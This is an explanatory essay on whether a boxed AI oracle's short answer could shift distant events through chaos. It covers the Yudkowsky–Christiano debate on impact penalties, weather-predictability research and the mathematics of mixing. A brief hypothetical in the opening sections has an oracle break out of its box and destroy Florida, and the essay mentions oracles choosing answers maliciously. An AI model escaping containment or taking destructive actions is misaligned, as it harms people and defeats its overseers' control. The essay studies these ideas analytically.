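# Can a boxed oracle's short answer change distant outcomes through chaos, or does its influence wash out?

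## What is the dispute about, and where did it begin?

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only intended output is answers to questions. Designers usually imagine it in a box, isolated physically and by software so that its answers are its only intended channel to the world. For example, it might run on a computer with no network connection in a sealed room. The idea appeals to people who fear that a very capable AI could pursue goals its makers never intended, because a system that can only answer questions looks easier to contain than one that can move money or run factories.

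An oracle's answers still affect the world, because people read them and act on them. A long answer could contain a persuasive argument, or a blueprint with a flaw that no reader will spot, so a natural precaution is to keep answers short. An oracle that may reply only "YES" or "NO" chooses between two messages that the questioner fixed in advance. It can lie, but it cannot argue or provide a design. If the question is also about pure mathematics, where the truth has no obvious bearing on anyone's life, the oracle seems able to do very little harm.

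Chaos is a problem for this reasoning. In a chaotic system, tiny differences between two starting states grow, on average exponentially, until the states are unrelated. Weather is the usual example. The butterfly effect is the growth of a tiny disturbance until it changes which large-scale events occur. Someone who has just read "YES" moves slightly differently than they would after reading "NO", and so stirs the air differently. If disturbances of that size affect where later storms form, then limiting the message's length does not limit its effects.

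Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued about this in 2012, in the comments under a blog post on a related subject. Yudkowsky gave the example of a one-word answer, "YES", that prevents a hurricane. Christiano replied that the hurricane remains as likely as it was before.

### Armstrong's post

Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published *The mathematics of reduced impact* on 16 February 2012 on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in rationality and AI. He thanked Christiano for his help and asked readers to help him quantify the intuition that if an AI has little impact, a world in which it never existed would not look very different from the world in which it does. Designers could then subtract this measure of difference from the AI's score, an arrangement now known as an impact penalty. Armstrong's running example was an AI that values paperclips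 only up to a thousand. With a good penalty, it would make its paperclips and otherwise leave the universe alone.

Measuring a difference requires two cases to compare, so Armstrong imagined a first AI that writes the program for a second one and sends it down a wire, where a random event has a small chance of erasing it. Before sending the program, the first AI forecasts what will happen if it gets through and what will happen if it is erased. Each forecast is an outcome distribution, meaning the probabilities of all possible outcomes given what is known or fixed beforehand. If the two forecasts are similar, the second AI counts as having little impact.

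Comparing the two forecasts literally fails because a future described down to the last atom either contains the second AI at work or does not. A future that is likely in one forecast therefore has a probability close to zero in the other, even if the AI does nothing important. Armstrong's remedy was coarse-graining, which means grouping detailed states that count as the same. For example, all the states with a hurricane over Florida form one group, regardless of where the individual raindrops are. He suggested grouping worlds by an enormous list of ordinary measurements, including the GDP of every country and the ticket prices of travelling circuses.

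He also illustrated why it is useful to coarse-grain in a chaotic world. To an observer tracking every particle, the species of a plant in Armstrong's back garden matters as much as the name of the next American president. A different plant would disturb the particles around it differently, the differences would grow and spread across the planet, and within eight minutes the sun's atoms would be in different positions. Armstrong thought that calling the plant by the right name in his head instead of the wrong one would have the same effect. The president matters more only if the observer coarse-grains, tracking averages such as temperature and pressure instead of individual atoms.

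In *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, Armstrong (2013) took the earlier suggestion he considered most promising and tried to build an example on it. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) looked for a general definition of "low impact". But the dispute over chaos began directly beneath the first post.

### The sneeze and the hurricane

Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and had by then written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than a decade, thought Armstrong's approach was mistaken. He argued that an AI with a large penalty on its effects would have to exert a great deal of power to cancel the butterfly effects it had caused. Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist who later led alignment research at OpenAI, shared his pessimism about this sort of boxing proposal but disagreed with this criticism. He offered a modest counterexample in which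 the AI sits in a well-insulated box, only its effects on the outside world over the next hour count, and the operators sterilise the box before they look inside.

Yudkowsky's argument was at first about hardware, and nobody had yet mentioned an answer or a person reading one. He wrote that physics is not stable enough for such a box, because even a different pattern of firing in the transistors will lead to larger and larger effects. Christiano granted that shuffling electrons might have large effects, but said that the penalty depends on what the AI believes. For any particular statement about the future, he argued, the AI will generally assign much the same probability however the electrons are shuffled. He added that he did not accept the argument from the butterfly effect in general, even for real probabilities rather than an AI's beliefs.

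Christiano then proposed comparing the possible futures by their "trace distance", a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are when the underlying events are quantum. Yudkowsky wanted something he could picture, so he wrote a short scene. A person asks an oracle whether Turing machine 29038402, an idealised computer running a fixed program, halts, meaning that the program eventually finishes. The oracle answers "YES". Seeing the answer makes the person sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The oracle realises this, breaks out of its box and destroys Florida itself, in the most hurricane-like way it can.

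The last step is a joke at the expense of impact penalties: the oracle wrecks Florida in order to put the world back on the course it would otherwise have taken. The steps before it make a claim about physics that stands whether or not the oracle has a penalty. They also get round the short answer completely. Nothing in the story depends on what "YES" means. The oracle has told the truth about a piece of mathematics, it has persuaded nobody of anything, and the sneeze is a reflex. Cutting the message from a page to a single word, which does protect against persuasion, gives no protection here, because a "NO" or a blank screen would also have left the reader moving and breathing in some particular way, with its own consequences for the weather. (One reader suggested teaching AI researchers techniques to prevent sneezing.)

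Christiano conceded in his reply that "my sneezing may be causally connected to the occurrence of a hurricane," but he denied that the sneeze had altered the hurricane's total probability. Many other random factors each contribute about as much as the sneeze does to a hurricane over Florida. While all of those are still undetermined, he argued, the probability after the sneeze equals the background probability. He offered a simplified model that applies parity (XOR), a rule whose result flips whenever any single yes/no input flips, to a million events, at least one of which is random.

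A commenter called wedrifid said the claim about probability was untrue, arguing that a "background probability" exists only in somebody's ignorance of what will happen. After an exchange with Christiano, wedrifid replaced the sneeze with a case in which the oracle could foresee where its answer would lead. Yudkowsky congratulated wedrifid and said he would have chosen something similar. Christiano wrote that the other side of the exchange no longer made any sense to him. He remained very doubtful that anyone could stop an oracle from choosing its answer maliciously, and said he had stayed in the argument only to show that butterfly effects from things like electron shuffling did not seem to be a problem.

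### Two meanings of "the answer changes the outcome"

Much of the misunderstanding between the two sides comes from the phrase "the answer changes the outcome," which has two meanings. It can mean that if everything else in the world were held fixed, down to the last molecule of air, a different answer would lead to a different event. It can also mean that if everything else were left as uncertain as it was, a different answer would change the event's probability. Yudkowsky makes the first claim in his scene about a hurricane that would have come and now does not, while Christiano denies the second.

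An action can change how a coin lands without significantly changing the odds of heads or tails. Christiano wrote that nothing he did at that moment would significantly affect the distribution of outcomes for a coin he tossed the next day. Suppose that a woman plans to toss a coin at noon tomorrow, and that today she either sneezes or does not. If she sneezes, she is delayed for a moment, goes to bed a little later, sleeps in a different position, and strikes the coin with slightly different force. Assume that by noon the sneeze has disturbed things so thoroughly that knowing the result she gets after sneezing would not help anyone predict the result she would have got otherwise.

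Nobody knows the exact state of her muscles or of the air in the room. So imagine 1,000 versions of the day, all of them consistent with what people do know, and let each version run twice, once without the sneeze and once with it. On average the results fall out like this:

| Result without the sneeze | Result with the sneeze | Number of versions |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 250 |
| Heads | Tails | 250 |
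| Tails | Heads | 250 |
| Tails | Tails | 250 |

In the two middle rows, 500 versions in all, the sneeze changes how the coin lands. In each of the 250 versions that go from heads to tails, the coin came up tails because she sneezed, and it would have come up heads if she hadn't. But across all the rows, there are 500 heads with or without the sneeze, so a gambler who hears about the sneeze has no reason to change his bet.

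Sensitivity is the chance that changing one input, with all others held fixed, changes the outcome. Comparing the two runs of each version of the day shows that it is one half here. The shift in odds is the change in an outcome's probability when one input is changed and the others remain uncertain. It can be calculated from the totals alone, and here it is zero because the changes from heads to tails cancel the changes from tails to heads.

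The changes need not cancel. Suppose the woman will toss a two-headed coin if the oracle answers "YES" and an ordinary coin if it answers "NO". Over 1,000 versions of the day, the ordinary coin lands tails in about 500, and in each of those a "YES" changes the result to heads. In the others, the result is heads either way. The answer changes the result in half of the versions, so the sensitivity is one half, as it was for the sneeze. But because every change is from tails to heads, the probability of heads rises from a half to certainty, and a gambler who learned the answer could make money from it. High sensitivity alone therefore does not show whether the odds have moved, although the odds cannot move unless the outcome changes in at least some versions.

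If Christiano is right, the hurricane works like the ordinary coin, except that it is a rarer event. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without the sneeze a hurricane destroys Florida in 20 out of 1,000 versions of a season. With the sneeze, and enough time for the disturbance to spread, a hurricane still destroys Florida in about 20 versions, but they are almost all different ones. Yudkowsky's scene takes place in one of the original 20, where the sneeze saves Florida. For each version like that, there is on average another where the sneeze causes a hurricane that destroys an otherwise safe Florida. The sneeze therefore changes the outcome in a little under 4 in 100 versions, which is the sensitivity, but it does not shift the odds. Everything in Yudkowsky's scene up to the point where the oracle leaves its box is consistent with these numbers.

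Armstrong had distinguished two ways of measuring an AI's effect before the argument began. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, he warned readers to calculate his measure of difference by first estimating the probability of a group of worlds with the second AI, then estimating it without, and then subtracting. Estimating directly how much the AI's presence would change things, he wrote, has a problem with chaos. His example was also a hurricane. If he suspects that the AI's presence will change where a hurricane strikes, he already knows that the direct difference is large, even if he has no clue where it will strike in either case. His separate forecasts with and without the AI can still agree, because he is equally ignorant of both locations. The same distinction appears in the table of coin tosses, where comparing the columns row by row shows 500 changes and comparing their totals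 shows none.

Yudkowsky and Christiano both assumed, without arguing for it, that a disturbance as slight as a sneeze can affect the weather over Florida.

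## How could a sneeze reach a distant storm?

Nobody can test that meteorological assumption directly, because the test would need a second Earth identical to ours except for the sneeze. The evidence comes from the theory of turbulence and from computer models of the atmosphere, which researchers can run twice from almost the same starting state. *Predictability of large-scale atmospheric motions* (2017) reviewed decades of such work, from simplified equations to the models that weather services use, and found chaos throughout. Meteorologists still disagree about how quickly small differences grow and whether some disturbances are too small to matter.

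### From a puff of air to a weather system

A sneeze drives a jet of air into the room. The jet breaks up into smaller and smaller eddies, and friction within the air soon turns nearly all of their motion into heat. But the sneeze still slightly changes where each bit of air is and how fast it moves, first in the room and later outside the window. The wind outdoors has its own eddies, with far more energy than any sneeze, and a slight displacement can change which eddy a bit of air ends up in. The wind's energy then makes the difference grow, and it can reach Florida even though the puff of air never gets close.

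A difference among eddies of one size spreads to eddies twice as large in roughly the time an eddy takes to turn over. Under the usual scaling rule for turbulence, and with a plausible strength of turbulence for a breezy day, an eddy ten metres across turns over in under a minute and one a kilometre across in about a quarter of an hour. If the air is turbulent all the way up, a disturbance could therefore grow from the size of a person to the size of a small cloud within about an hour. On a still night it would take longer.

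*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes the remaining steps, following a scheme Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2007. The first is convection, in which warm, moist air rises, its water vapour condenses, and the heat released makes it rise faster. Where the air is already close to rising, a tiny difference can determine when and where a cloud forms. Where convection is active, two versions of the atmosphere that start almost identical develop unrelated cloud patterns within 6 to 12 hours.

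Each storm cloud also pushes air outwards at its top and sets off gravity waves, which are ripples that form when buoyancy returns displaced air towards its old level. Over the next day or so, the outflow and the waves carry the differences away from the clouds. The disturbed air then settles into the balance between pressure and the Earth's rotation that governs large weather systems, leaving the two versions with slightly different highs and lows. Those differences roughly double every day. After about two weeks, even the largest, planet-wide patterns in one version are unrelated to those in the other.

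Hurricanes form in the tropics, where a small disturbance seems to take longer to grow to its full effect. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) reports that in earlier experiments with models detailed enough to simulate storm clouds, errors stopped growing after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics. A sneeze three days before landfall therefore probably comes too late to keep a hurricane from hitting Florida.

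### How far ahead is the horizon?

A forecaster wants to know how long a small error in today's measurements takes to ruin the forecast. The same calculation gives the time a small disturbance takes to change the weather. Let δ be the size of the difference at the start and Δ its size when the two versions are no more alike than two weather maps picked at random. If the difference grows exponentially at a rate λ, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent, then after a time t it has size δe^(λt). Setting this equal to Δ gives the horizon:

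T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose errors double every two days. Then λ is ln 2 divided by 2, or about 0.35 per day. A forecaster whose measurements become ten times finer reduces δ by a factor of ten, which adds ln 10 ÷ 0.35, or about 6.6 days, to the forecast. Another tenfold improvement adds only another 6.6 days. For other doubling times:

| Errors double every | Tenfold finer knowledge adds | A disturbance one millionth of Δ takes over after |
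|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.3 days | 20 days |
| 2 days | 6.6 days | 40 days |
| 5 days | 16.6 days | 100 days |

The five-day figure is the oldest and comes from an early computer model that Charney and colleagues used in 1966. Vonich and Hakim point out that the two-week limit on weather forecasts began as an extrapolation from that result. Current models give about one day. The last column applies to the sneeze, although one millionth is an invented figure. An error in that figure makes little difference because the time depends on its logarithm. If the disturbance is a thousand times weaker and doubles once a day, it needs only about ten days longer to reach the same size. A hurricane season lasts six months, so the disturbance from a sneeze in spring has plenty of time to grow.

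The formula assumes that differences of every size grow at the same rate. In 1969 Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist whose 1963 paper helped found the study of chaos, argued that in the atmosphere the smallest differences grow fastest. A forecaster who starts measuring eddies half as large as before can extend the forecast only by the time that errors in those eddies take to spread to larger ones. This time is shorter for smaller eddies, so each further halving adds less. If these gains shrink fast enough, their total is finite, and no measurement, however fine, can extend the forecast past a fixed limit.

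Tim Palmer, a climate physicist at Oxford, puts the argument into symbols in *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect*. Let k be the wavenumber, which doubles each time the eddies halve in size, and let u(k) be their typical speed. An error passes from wavenumber 2k to wavenumber k in about one turnover time, τ(k), which is proportional to 1/(k·u(k)). In the kind of turbulence Lorenz considered, this works out as k^(−2/3), so each halving in size multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If the last and slowest step takes a time τ, the whole climb takes

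τ × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …)

Even with infinitely many terms, the sum is only about 2.7τ. The first ten terms, which cover eddies down to about a thousandth of the size of the largest, make up 99 per cent of it, so perfect knowledge of all the smaller eddies would lengthen the forecast by about one per cent.

The conclusion depends on how the speed of eddies varies with their size. If speed were proportional to size, all eddies would take equally long to turn over, every term in the sum would equal 1, and each improvement in measurement would add as much forecast time as the one before. Both patterns occur in the atmosphere. Selz and Craig note that the observed spectrum of wind energy changes at around 400 kilometres, from Lorenz's pattern below that size to the steeper one above it. A disturbance the size of a sneeze has to grow through the sizes below 400 kilometres, where the sum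 is finite.

Lorenz first illustrated this with a seagull. Dale Durran, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Washington, told Gizmodo that another meteorologist, Phil Merilees, suggested the butterfly for the title of Lorenz's 1972 talk. In it, Lorenz asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. He also said that a flap able to set off a tornado could equally well prevent one. Yudkowsky made the same point about a sneeze forty years later.

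Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, argue from the historical record that Lorenz used the phrase to mean the finite horizon of his 1969 paper, which is more than ordinary sensitivity to starting conditions. They consider it an open question whether the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, have such a horizon. They think evidence from simplified simulators and real forecasts supports one for disturbances that are small by weather standards but still much larger than the swirls that friction smooths away. They also find that the effect comes and goes, and that forecasters who run many slightly different forecasts at once can see in advance when it will be strong.

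The two accounts differ on how long a sneeze would take to affect the largest weather patterns. On Lorenz's account, the disturbance reaches them within a few weeks, almost regardless of how small it was. If the simple formula holds at every size, a very weak disturbance takes longer, perhaps months.

### Running the weather twice

Selz and Craig tested the idea with ICON, a physics-based model from the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology. They started from the atmosphere of 26 June 2021, a day with strong thunderstorms over North America, and made five copies that differed by one thousandth of the uncertainty in a modern estimate of the atmosphere's state. Where that estimate might be wrong by a metre per second of wind, the copies differed by about a millimetre per second. They ran the copies for three days on a grid with points 2.5 kilometres apart, fine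 enough to simulate thunderstorms directly, and again on grids of 20, 40 and 80 kilometres, where a simplified formula represents the storms.

To measure how far the copies had drifted apart, they calculated the energy in the differences between the copies' winds high in the atmosphere. On the finest grid, this energy grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours, so the typical difference in wind speed grew about 300-fold. If the energy had doubled once a day, it would have grown by only about 40 per cent in that time. The differences were largest where rain was falling, as expected if convection drives the growth. After about two days, the growth slowed to one doubling a day.

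Selz and Craig then looked for a finite horizon by reducing the size of the starting differences in ten steps, from the full uncertainty down to a thousandth of it, and running the model for 45 days each time. Between the full uncertainty and a tenth of it, smaller differences lengthened the useful forecast at a steady rate, as the horizon formula predicts. Below a tenth, further reductions added less time, and the forecasts stopped being useful after 12 to 13 days however small the differences were. The 2.5-kilometre version needed too much computation to run for 45 days, so this limit was measured only on the coarser grids.

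This experiment is good evidence about how disturbances grow once they are about the size of a cloud, though it used only one starting date and five copies. It is weaker evidence about a sneeze. Selz and Craig disturbed the whole globe at once, including the places where thunderstorms were about to form, while a sneeze disturbs one room and its effects have to reach a thunderstorm. The grid points are also 2.5 kilometres apart, too far to represent a room, so the experiment leaves out everything that happens before a disturbance reaches the size of a cloud.

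A next step is to disturb a single place in a model and see how far the effect travels, but this test can give a false result. In *Seeding Chaos*, Ancell, Bogusz and colleagues (2018) found that any difference between two runs of the Weather Research and Forecasting Model (WRF) spread through the entire simulated region at many times the speed of sound, which no real disturbance of the air can do. This seems to happen because the model combines values from many neighbouring grid points to calculate how temperature or wind varies from place to place, so each time step carries small numerical errors across several of them. Filters did not get rid of the problem.

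The errors began at around a millionth of a degree. Where moist air was rising and condensing, they could grow within a day into differences as large as a region of heavy rain or a supercell, a rotating thunderstorm. In a conference talk, *The Issue of Chaos Seeding within Experiments Designed to Study Inadvertent Weather Modification* (2018), the same team said the noise is probably harmless where the air is dry, and presented two statistical techniques for separating it from real effects. Without these techniques, a researcher who adds irrigation to farmland in the model and sees a distant storm change the next day may mistake the effect of rounding errors for an effect of the irrigation.

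Ancell and colleagues' finding undermines any simulation in which a local disturbance seems to affect distant weather almost at once. Even sound needs nearly six hours to cover 7,000 kilometres, and the winds that would carry most of a sneeze's influence need days. But the finding also supports part of Yudkowsky's story. The errors reached the storms by an unphysical route, but once there they grew from a millionth of a degree until they produced a different thunderstorm. The model's moist air would presumably have amplified a real disturbance of that size in the same way. Selz and Craig's main result does not depend on how fast disturbances spread, because theirs were everywhere from the start.

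### Does friction get there first?

Palmer's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024), in *Physics Today*, describes the finite horizon and calls the popular story of the butterfly and the tornado folklore that is not quite right. *Butterfly effects* (Pielke, Shen and Zeng, 2024), a letter to the magazine, goes further and argues that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas at all, because its disturbance is so small that molecular friction dominates. Friction acts much faster on small swirls than on large ones, so a swirl ten times as wide lasts about a hundred times as long. On this view, friction turns the flap's motion into heat before any larger eddy can take it up.

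Shen has also criticised the theory behind the finite horizon. In a series of papers summarised by Vonich and Hakim, he and his colleagues point out that Lorenz's 1969 model leaves out friction and the process by which storms draw energy from the contrast between warm and cold air. They conclude that the model illustrates chaos well but cannot be used to determine how far ahead the real atmosphere is predictable. Lorenz later accepted this criticism.

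However, Selz and Craig wrote in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023) that a disturbance's width no longer matters once the disturbance is weak enough. They cited earlier simulations in which tiny errors at any scale led to rapid error growth in the smallest eddies, and the errors then spread to larger scales. A disturbance can also shrink before it grows. When Vonich and Hakim added weak random noise to a machine-learning weather model, the differences decayed at first, but from the third day onwards they doubled about once a day. In the horizon formula, early damping makes δ smaller, which delays the result but prevents it only if nothing of the disturbance is left.

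That reply is persuasive for disturbances that a weather model can represent. None of these models can represent a wingbeat, and Palmer and colleagues did not claim that their evidence applied at the small scales where friction dominates. So the two camps are closer than the exchange in the magazine suggests. A sneeze is a better candidate than a butterfly because it moves air over metres, well above those scales. For disturbances much smaller than either, *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) notes that thermal noise, the random motion of molecules, also becomes significant.

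*Butterfly effect*, a page by the New England Complex Systems Institute, raises a different objection, that a storm needs particular conditions and so most of the time nothing a butterfly does has any connection with one. This is plausible for the next few days, especially if the butterfly lives in dry, stable air, where the noise in WRF had little effect. It is much less plausible for the next few months, because there are always thunderstorms somewhere on Earth and the wind will sooner or later carry a trace of the disturbance to some of them. The weakest part of the case for the sneeze is still the disturbance's path from the room to the first cloud. That part rests on the theory of turbulence, and no global weather model can simulate it.

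### Evidence from machine-learning models

Machine-learning weather models contain few or no physics equations. A neural network is trained on about forty years of reconstructed past weather to predict the atmosphere, usually 6 to 24 hours ahead, and it makes longer forecasts by taking its own output as the next input. The best of these models now match or beat physics-based forecasts with a small fraction of the computation. If tiny disturbances mattered as much as Lorenz thought, one might expect models this accurate to reproduce their effects.

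The AI weather models tested so far do not reproduce the rain-driven early growth of small differences. In their 2023 paper, Selz and Craig gave Pangu-Weather the same thousandth-size differences that they gave ICON. After three days, the energy in the differences between Pangu's forecasts was about 100,000 times too small. The 2026 paper extended the test to six models with very different designs. Pangu and Aurora showed no rapid early growth, and it seemed that better measurements could extend their forecasts without limit. GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed some early growth, but it came from numerical noise and was unconnected with rain. In FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, this growth vanished when Selz and Craig ran the models on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips.

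All six models still show ordinary chaos, with differences that roughly double each day once they are large enough, but they lack the faster growth of very small differences. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They tested the idea on a simplified mathematical atmosphere, with 8 slow variables for large weather patterns and 256 fast ones for small-scale motion. They trained 12 networks of the same design, varying only how much detail the training data contained. A network trained only on the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them well but missed the rapid growth. Training on all the detail reproduced that growth, but the forecasts were about seven times worse.

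Pangu, which comes in versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time, showed a similar trade-off. The 24-hour version has useful skill for 9.3 days and no burst of early growth, while the 1-hour version has growth resembling ICON's but useful skill for only 2.0 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that this growth is the real effect, partly because the 1-hour version produces more small-scale variation than its training data contain. Still, their results explain how a model can forecast well without the effect, by learning the average influence of small motions on large ones without having to follow each small motion. Such a model's weak response to a tiny disturbance is therefore poor evidence that the real atmosphere would also respond weakly.

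Vonich and Hakim draw nearly the opposite conclusion. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a GraphCast forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and repeatedly adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. This cut the average error at ten days by 86 per cent. In 61 of the cases, they used more precise arithmetic and fitted the forecast to 32 days of weather. Those forecasts stayed useful by the standard measure for 27.5 days and kept some statistically detectable skill for 33. They argue that no such starting states should exist if small-scale errors impose a two-week limit, and suggest that small motions may have only a weak influence on large ones.

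The method requires the next month's weather in advance, so it cannot yet improve a real forecast. It also may not have found the true state of the atmosphere, because a starting state contains many adjustable numbers and some of the adjustments may compensate for GraphCast's errors. Vonich and Hakim checked this by running Pangu from the adjusted starting states. Four days into the forecast, Pangu's error had fallen by 21 per cent and GraphCast's by 62 per cent, so much of the gain was specific to GraphCast.

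In their follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting state alone and adjusted the network instead, and the forecasts improved by a similar amount. A close fit to past weather therefore cannot show whether the starting state or the model was wrong. Selz and Craig consider physics-based models more reliable on this question. Their view is safer because fitting can easily hide a model's errors, although Vonich and Hakim have shown that the two-week limit is less certain than textbooks suggest.

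Even if Vonich and Hakim are right, the sneeze's effect is only delayed, because differences in GraphCast still double about once a day after their initial decay. If small motions influence large ones only weakly, less of the sneeze's effect reaches the large weather patterns. At that doubling rate, each thousandfold reduction delays the effect by about ten days.

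## Why would the odds of the storm stay the same?

A sneeze could decide whether a hurricane strikes Florida without changing the hurricane's probability. In the comments under *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Christiano explained that many chaotic systems with a lot of random input settle into an equilibrium distribution, which a change to a few inputs does not disturb, and that because the system is chaotic, even quite large changes do not disturb it. On this view, the same stretching that makes two nearly identical versions of the weather diverge also makes their odds agree.

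### The doubling map

The doubling map, a rule simple enough to work by hand, shows both effects. It takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, and drops any whole-number part (x → 2x mod 1). Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.6, then 0.2 (from 1.2), then 0.4, then 0.8, and so on. Nothing about it is random. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole-number part deletes the digit that has crossed the point, so the second digit after the point becomes the first.

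If two starting numbers share their first 40 binary digits and their later digits are unrelated, they are less than 2⁻⁴⁰ apart, which is under a trillionth. The gap roughly doubles at every step. After 40 steps the shared digits are gone, and the two numbers are as unrelated as two picked at random.

Now suppose an observer knows only that the starting number lies in an interval of width 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth, with every position in it equally likely. Each step doubles the interval's width, so after 20 steps it covers the whole range from 0 to 1 exactly once, with every part of the range equally likely. If a number below 0.02 stands for a hurricane, the probability of a hurricane at step 20 is 2 per cent wherever the interval started, whether near 0.3 or near 0.7.

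In this model, a sneeze changes the starting number by about a trillionth. By about step 40 that change has grown to the size of the whole range, so it can cause or prevent a hurricane. But the observer's uncertainty about the starting number is a million times larger than the change, so it fills the range by step 20, about 20 steps before the sneeze matters. Shifting the observer's whole interval of possible starting numbers by a trillionth doesn't change its width, so it still fills the range at step 20, and the odds of a hurricane stay at 2 per cent.

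### Mixing

The general property is mixing, by which a chaotic system carries different starting distributions towards the same long-run distribution. Park, in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, an essay on what the butterfly effect does to the idea of a cause, states it as a limit. For any event A at the start and any event B at a later time t,

P(B at time t | A at time 0) → P(B) as t → ∞

The left side is the probability of B given that A happened, and P(B) is the long-run probability of B, whatever happened at the start. J. Willard Gibbs, one of the founders of statistical mechanics, compared the process to a drop of ink in a glass of water. Wherever the drop goes in, the water ends up the same shade throughout. Park writes that changes such as a sneeze "reshuffle an already shuffled deck." If A is a sneeze in April and B is a hurricane over Florida in September, the probability of B approaches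 P(B) with or without the sneeze, so the two probabilities approach each other.

The limit doesn't show how long this takes. For the weather, useful forecasts reach only about two weeks ahead, which gives a rough idea. If a complete weather map from one day in April is almost no help in predicting the weather on a particular day in September, knowing about a single sneeze that April can hardly help more.

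P(B) also depends on the date. Unlike the ink and the doubling map, the atmosphere keeps gaining energy from the sun and losing it to friction. Park explains that systems of this kind settle onto an attractor, a set of states that they keep returning to, and that the weather's attractor shifts with the seasons. A hurricane over Florida is much more likely in September than in January, whatever anyone did in April. Starting distributions that differed in April still converge, but the distribution they converge on changes through the year.

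Nobody has proved this mathematically for the real atmosphere. Park notes that it is notoriously difficult to prove that even a much simplified system is chaotic. The case for the weather rests on models and on measurements of how fast similar weather patterns diverge, so its strength depends on how accurate those are.

### How far apart are two sets of odds?

Mathematicians measure the disagreement between two distributions by their total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that the two give to any event:

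d(P, Q) = max |P(B) − Q(B)|, taken over all events B

The distance, d, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. For the woman who tosses a two-headed coin after a "YES" and an ordinary coin after a "NO", it is one half, because heads has probability 1 in the first case and one half in the second. The distance also measures how well a gambler can tell two distributions apart. If someone secretly picks one of them by a fair coin toss and shows him a single outcome drawn from it, he can name the right distribution with probability at most (1 + d)/2, so at d = 0 he can only guess. Armstrong's first idea for a penalty, adding up the differences in probability over every possible world, gives exactly twice this distance.

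Chaos can turn a tiny difference between two states into a large one, but it cannot increase the difference between two probability distributions. In a deterministic system, every starting state either leads to a September hurricane or does not, so the probability of the hurricane is the probability of the set of starting states that lead to it. If two starting distributions differ by at most one in a million on every set of starting states, the hurricane's probability also differs by at most one in a million. In the doubling map, moving an interval of width 2⁻²⁰ along by 2⁻⁴⁰ changes the probability of any set of starting states by at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The nudge therefore cannot change the probability of any outcome by more than that at any step, even before the interval has filled the range.

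This doesn't settle the matter, because the distance between the two distributions starts close to 1 rather than close to 0. A room where somebody has just sneezed is easy to tell from a room where nobody has. For the hurricane's odds to stay the same, the part of that distance that is relevant to hurricanes has to shrink later.

### The distance that never shrinks

In the doubling map, the distance shrinks because each step discards a digit. Both 0.3 and 0.8 lead to 0.6, so the 0.6 doesn't reveal which came before. In classical mechanics, the exact present state of a closed system, one that nothing enters or leaves, fixes both its exact past and its exact future. In that sense the system is reversible, and sets of earlier and later states correspond one to one. The argument that the distance cannot grow therefore also works backwards in time, so the distance cannot shrink either. If the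 distance between the full, detailed distributions is close to 1 just after the sneeze, it is just as close to 1 in September.

The baker's map, which Park describes in an appendix, shows why that doesn't contradict mixing, though it appears to. A baker stretches a square of dough to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle and puts the right half on top of the left. Each crumb's horizontal position follows the doubling map, but the digit that the doubling map would delete becomes the first digit of the crumb's vertical position, so the baker could undo every step.

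Suppose two upright columns of dough stand side by side, each about a millionth (2⁻²⁰) of the square's width. After 40 steps, each column has become about a million flat strips with the same total area, evenly spaced from the bottom of the square to the top and each thinner than a trillionth of the square's height. The two sets of strips are interleaved but don't overlap, so the event "the crumb lies in one of the first column's strips" has probability 1 if the crumb started in the first column and 0 if it started in the second. The total variation distance between the two distributions is therefore still 1. But an ordinary event, such as "the crumb lies in the top half", now has the same probability for both columns. The definition of mixing concerns a fixed event B as time grows, so it doesn't cover events that distinguish the columns, which have to get finer with every step.

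The distance falls when an observer stops following every detail. If he reads the vertical position to only three decimal places, which is called coarse-graining, each band he can distinguish holds about a thousand strips from each column, and the distance nearly vanishes. Noise has the same effect, because a random jolt that moves each crumb up or down by a thousandth of the square's height blurs the strips together. If the observer ignores the vertical position altogether, he is left with the doubling map, where the distance reaches exactly zero after 20 steps.

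Quantum mechanics has the same limit. The trace distance, which Christiano proposed to Yudkowsky, is the largest difference in probability that any measurement could reveal between two quantum states. A closed quantum system also evolves reversibly, so the trace distance between two of its possible states stays constant. The distance can shrink if noise gets in or if one ignores part of the system (physicists call this "tracing out" that part).

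Christiano's boldest claim therefore needs a restriction. He claimed that varying one input to a chaotic system with many random inputs produces distributions that are very close by natural measures of distance, and that a suitable version of this holds for quantum events. For complete descriptions of a closed world, this is false unless the distributions started close together. Aware of a difficulty here, he applied his claim about trace distance only after tracing out the inside of the AI's box, and he wrote that he was "not super confident" even of that. He explained that his earlier comment had been about the probabilities of measurements, not entire states of affairs.

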